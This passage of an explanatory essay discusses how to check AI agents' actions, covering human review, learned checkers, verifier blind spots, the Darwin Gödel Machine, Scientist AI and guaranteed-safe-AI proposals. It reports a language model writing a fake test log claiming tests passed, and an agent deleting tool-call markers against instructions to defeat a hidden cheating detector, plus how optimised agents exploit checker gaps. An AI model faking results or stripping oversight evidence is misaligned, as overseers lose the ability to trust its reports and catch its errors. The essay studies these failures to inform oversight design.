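Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. The article also doesn't report how many safe commands the classifier blocked. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier blocks 1% of the safe ones, only about 8% of the commands it blocks are dangerous.

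The experiment also didn't test people's outside knowledge, because the danger was visible in the command itself and they only had to pay attention to spot it. An accountant who remembers two pallets arriving from Norvik knows something that a classifier can't find in the log. In ordinary use, people rejected only 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of Claude's plans. They may have read the plans more closely, or it may be easier to see that a plan misses the point of a task.

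Human review therefore makes most sense for a few decisions where the person can add something. If the accountant reviews only the 65 actions that the automatic check stopped, one in four of the actions reviewed is wrong, compared with one in 50 if the accountant reviews all 1,000. The accountant should also see the delivery notes, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary has less information than the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

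### When proposals are optimised to pass

An agent's proposals start to depend on the check when the agent learns from its rejections, or when a developer keeps whichever version of the agent passes most often. Agents then exploit gaps in the check, much as policies exploit errors in a learned model.

Suppose again that the check catches 16 of 20 wrong actions, but that training now rewards the agent for passing the check. The agent changes its behaviour in those 16 cases. It now acts correctly in eight of them and makes mistakes the check can't detect in the other eight. The check now catches no errors, so the agent looks perfect to a manager who sees only the approval rate, but the number of wrong actions that go ahead has risen from four to 12.

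*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated a system that learns only from the errors its checker catches. Errors in the checker's blind spot persisted, leaving an error rate of 0.25. Four checkers with independent blind spots reduced it to 0.14. Perfect audits of a random 40% of items reduced it only to 0.22, because most audits covered items the checker already judged well. The simulation assumes that a blind spot exists, so it can't show how large the effect is in real systems.

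The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a real system that optimises agents against a test. The name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. The system repeats four steps:

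1. It picks a coding agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a change to its code, such as a better editing tool.
3. The agent makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It enters the archive with its score if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

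Only the code around the agents' language model changes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes also helped with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks in the agent from the SWE-bench run, compared with 19% in the original agent.

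Some of the gain on the test tasks came from selection. The best Polyglot agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The check therefore somewhat overestimated the improvement, though most of it was real.

The system also produced false evidence. In one run, the language model wrote a command to run six tests and a report that all six had passed, but it had never called the tool. The made-up log became part of the agent's input, so the agent later treated its change as tested, according to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the company behind the project.

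Zhang and colleagues then asked the DGM to solve this problem. The agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the model wrote the markers itself, it was imitating a tool call, and a detection program lowered the agent's score. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means. Another removed the markers from its own code, against explicit instructions, and scored a perfect 2 after only two changes. The detection program found no imitated markers, although the model could still invent results.

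The researchers had hidden the detection program from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the program was visible. Hiding it was not enough, because the detector relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced. If a harness had recorded tool calls outside the agent's reach, the agent could not have removed that evidence. The archive's history of every code change, which people could read, exposed the trick.

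Later systems give agents control over more of their own machinery. In the DGM, the procedure that selects agents and manages the archive was fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a 2026 successor in which agents can also modify the procedure for making modifications. This makes it more important to protect the tests and their records.

### A predictor with no goals

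One response is to build the checker as a different kind of system from the agent. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, concerned that highly capable agents could escape human control, propose a "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. Its world model would generate theories to explain what it has observed, and a separate component would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold.

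This differs from asking another model for its opinion because a Scientist AI keeps several theories. Suppose the observations make it 80% likely that Norvik sends duplicates and 20% likely that it ships in halves. A model that reports only its best guess would approve the cancellation, while a Scientist AI would report a 20% chance of cancelling a genuine bill, which is far above any sensible threshold.

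A long-standing objection to predictors of this kind is that they become agents. Anyone can ask a capable predictor which action would best achieve a goal, then carry out the answer. Training might also produce hidden goals, since a system whose answers influence events could learn to give answers that make its predictions come true. To address hidden goals, Bengio and colleagues propose a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the world. People could also limit the system to counterfactual questions, about hypothetical situations that its answers can't influence. These measures make the predictor less likely to develop goals, but they can't stop someone from connecting it to tools. The guardrail partly addresses that problem, because it assumes that other people will build agents anyway.

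The theories a checker lacks may matter more than the ones it has. If none of its theories includes half-deliveries, it will estimate a probability of harm close to zero, and the calculation will look just as rigorous. A predictor that learns from the same data as the agent could easily have the same gap. Anthropic's classifier, introduced in 2026, similarly judges commands and leaves the task to the agent, but it decides whether to block a command without calculating a probability of harm from competing theories.

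### A proof about a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical technology, and that above some level of risk, developers should have to demonstrate safety. Their approach uses a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

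For the invoice agent, the specification might forbid cancelling any invoice for goods that arrived. The world model might include the rule that every delivery produces a delivery note, and the verifier could prove that the agent's software cancels an invoice only when no matching note exists. Nobody would have to trust the agent's reasoning or understand how its language model works. Proving that an action stays within limits is also a more modest goal than the Gödel machine's, which is to prove that a change is an improvement.

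The main objection is that an action proved safe in the world model can still do harm in the real world. If the warehouse loses a delivery note, the agent cancels a genuine bill even though the proof is valid. Nobody can write down complete rules for how suppliers, warehouse workers and fraudsters behave, and a goal such as protecting the relationship with Norvik is just as hard to specify.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow the guarantee to be a limit on a probability, and the world model to include its own uncertainty. If at most 1% of deliveries lack a note, the verifier can prove that the agent cancels at most 1% of genuine bills. People can then argue about the 1%, which they can test against warehouse records, instead of about the agent's intentions. But someone has to establish that figure, and it may change when the warehouse hires new staff.

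Work from 2026 shows progress on small versions of the idea, such as the verifier in Qu's Active Epistemic Control and the simulators that agents write as code. Detecting a wrong rule remains unsolved. A verifier could prove a plan safe under either the rule that a box stops at a wall or the rule that it stops at column 7, but the proof would not show whether the rule was correct.
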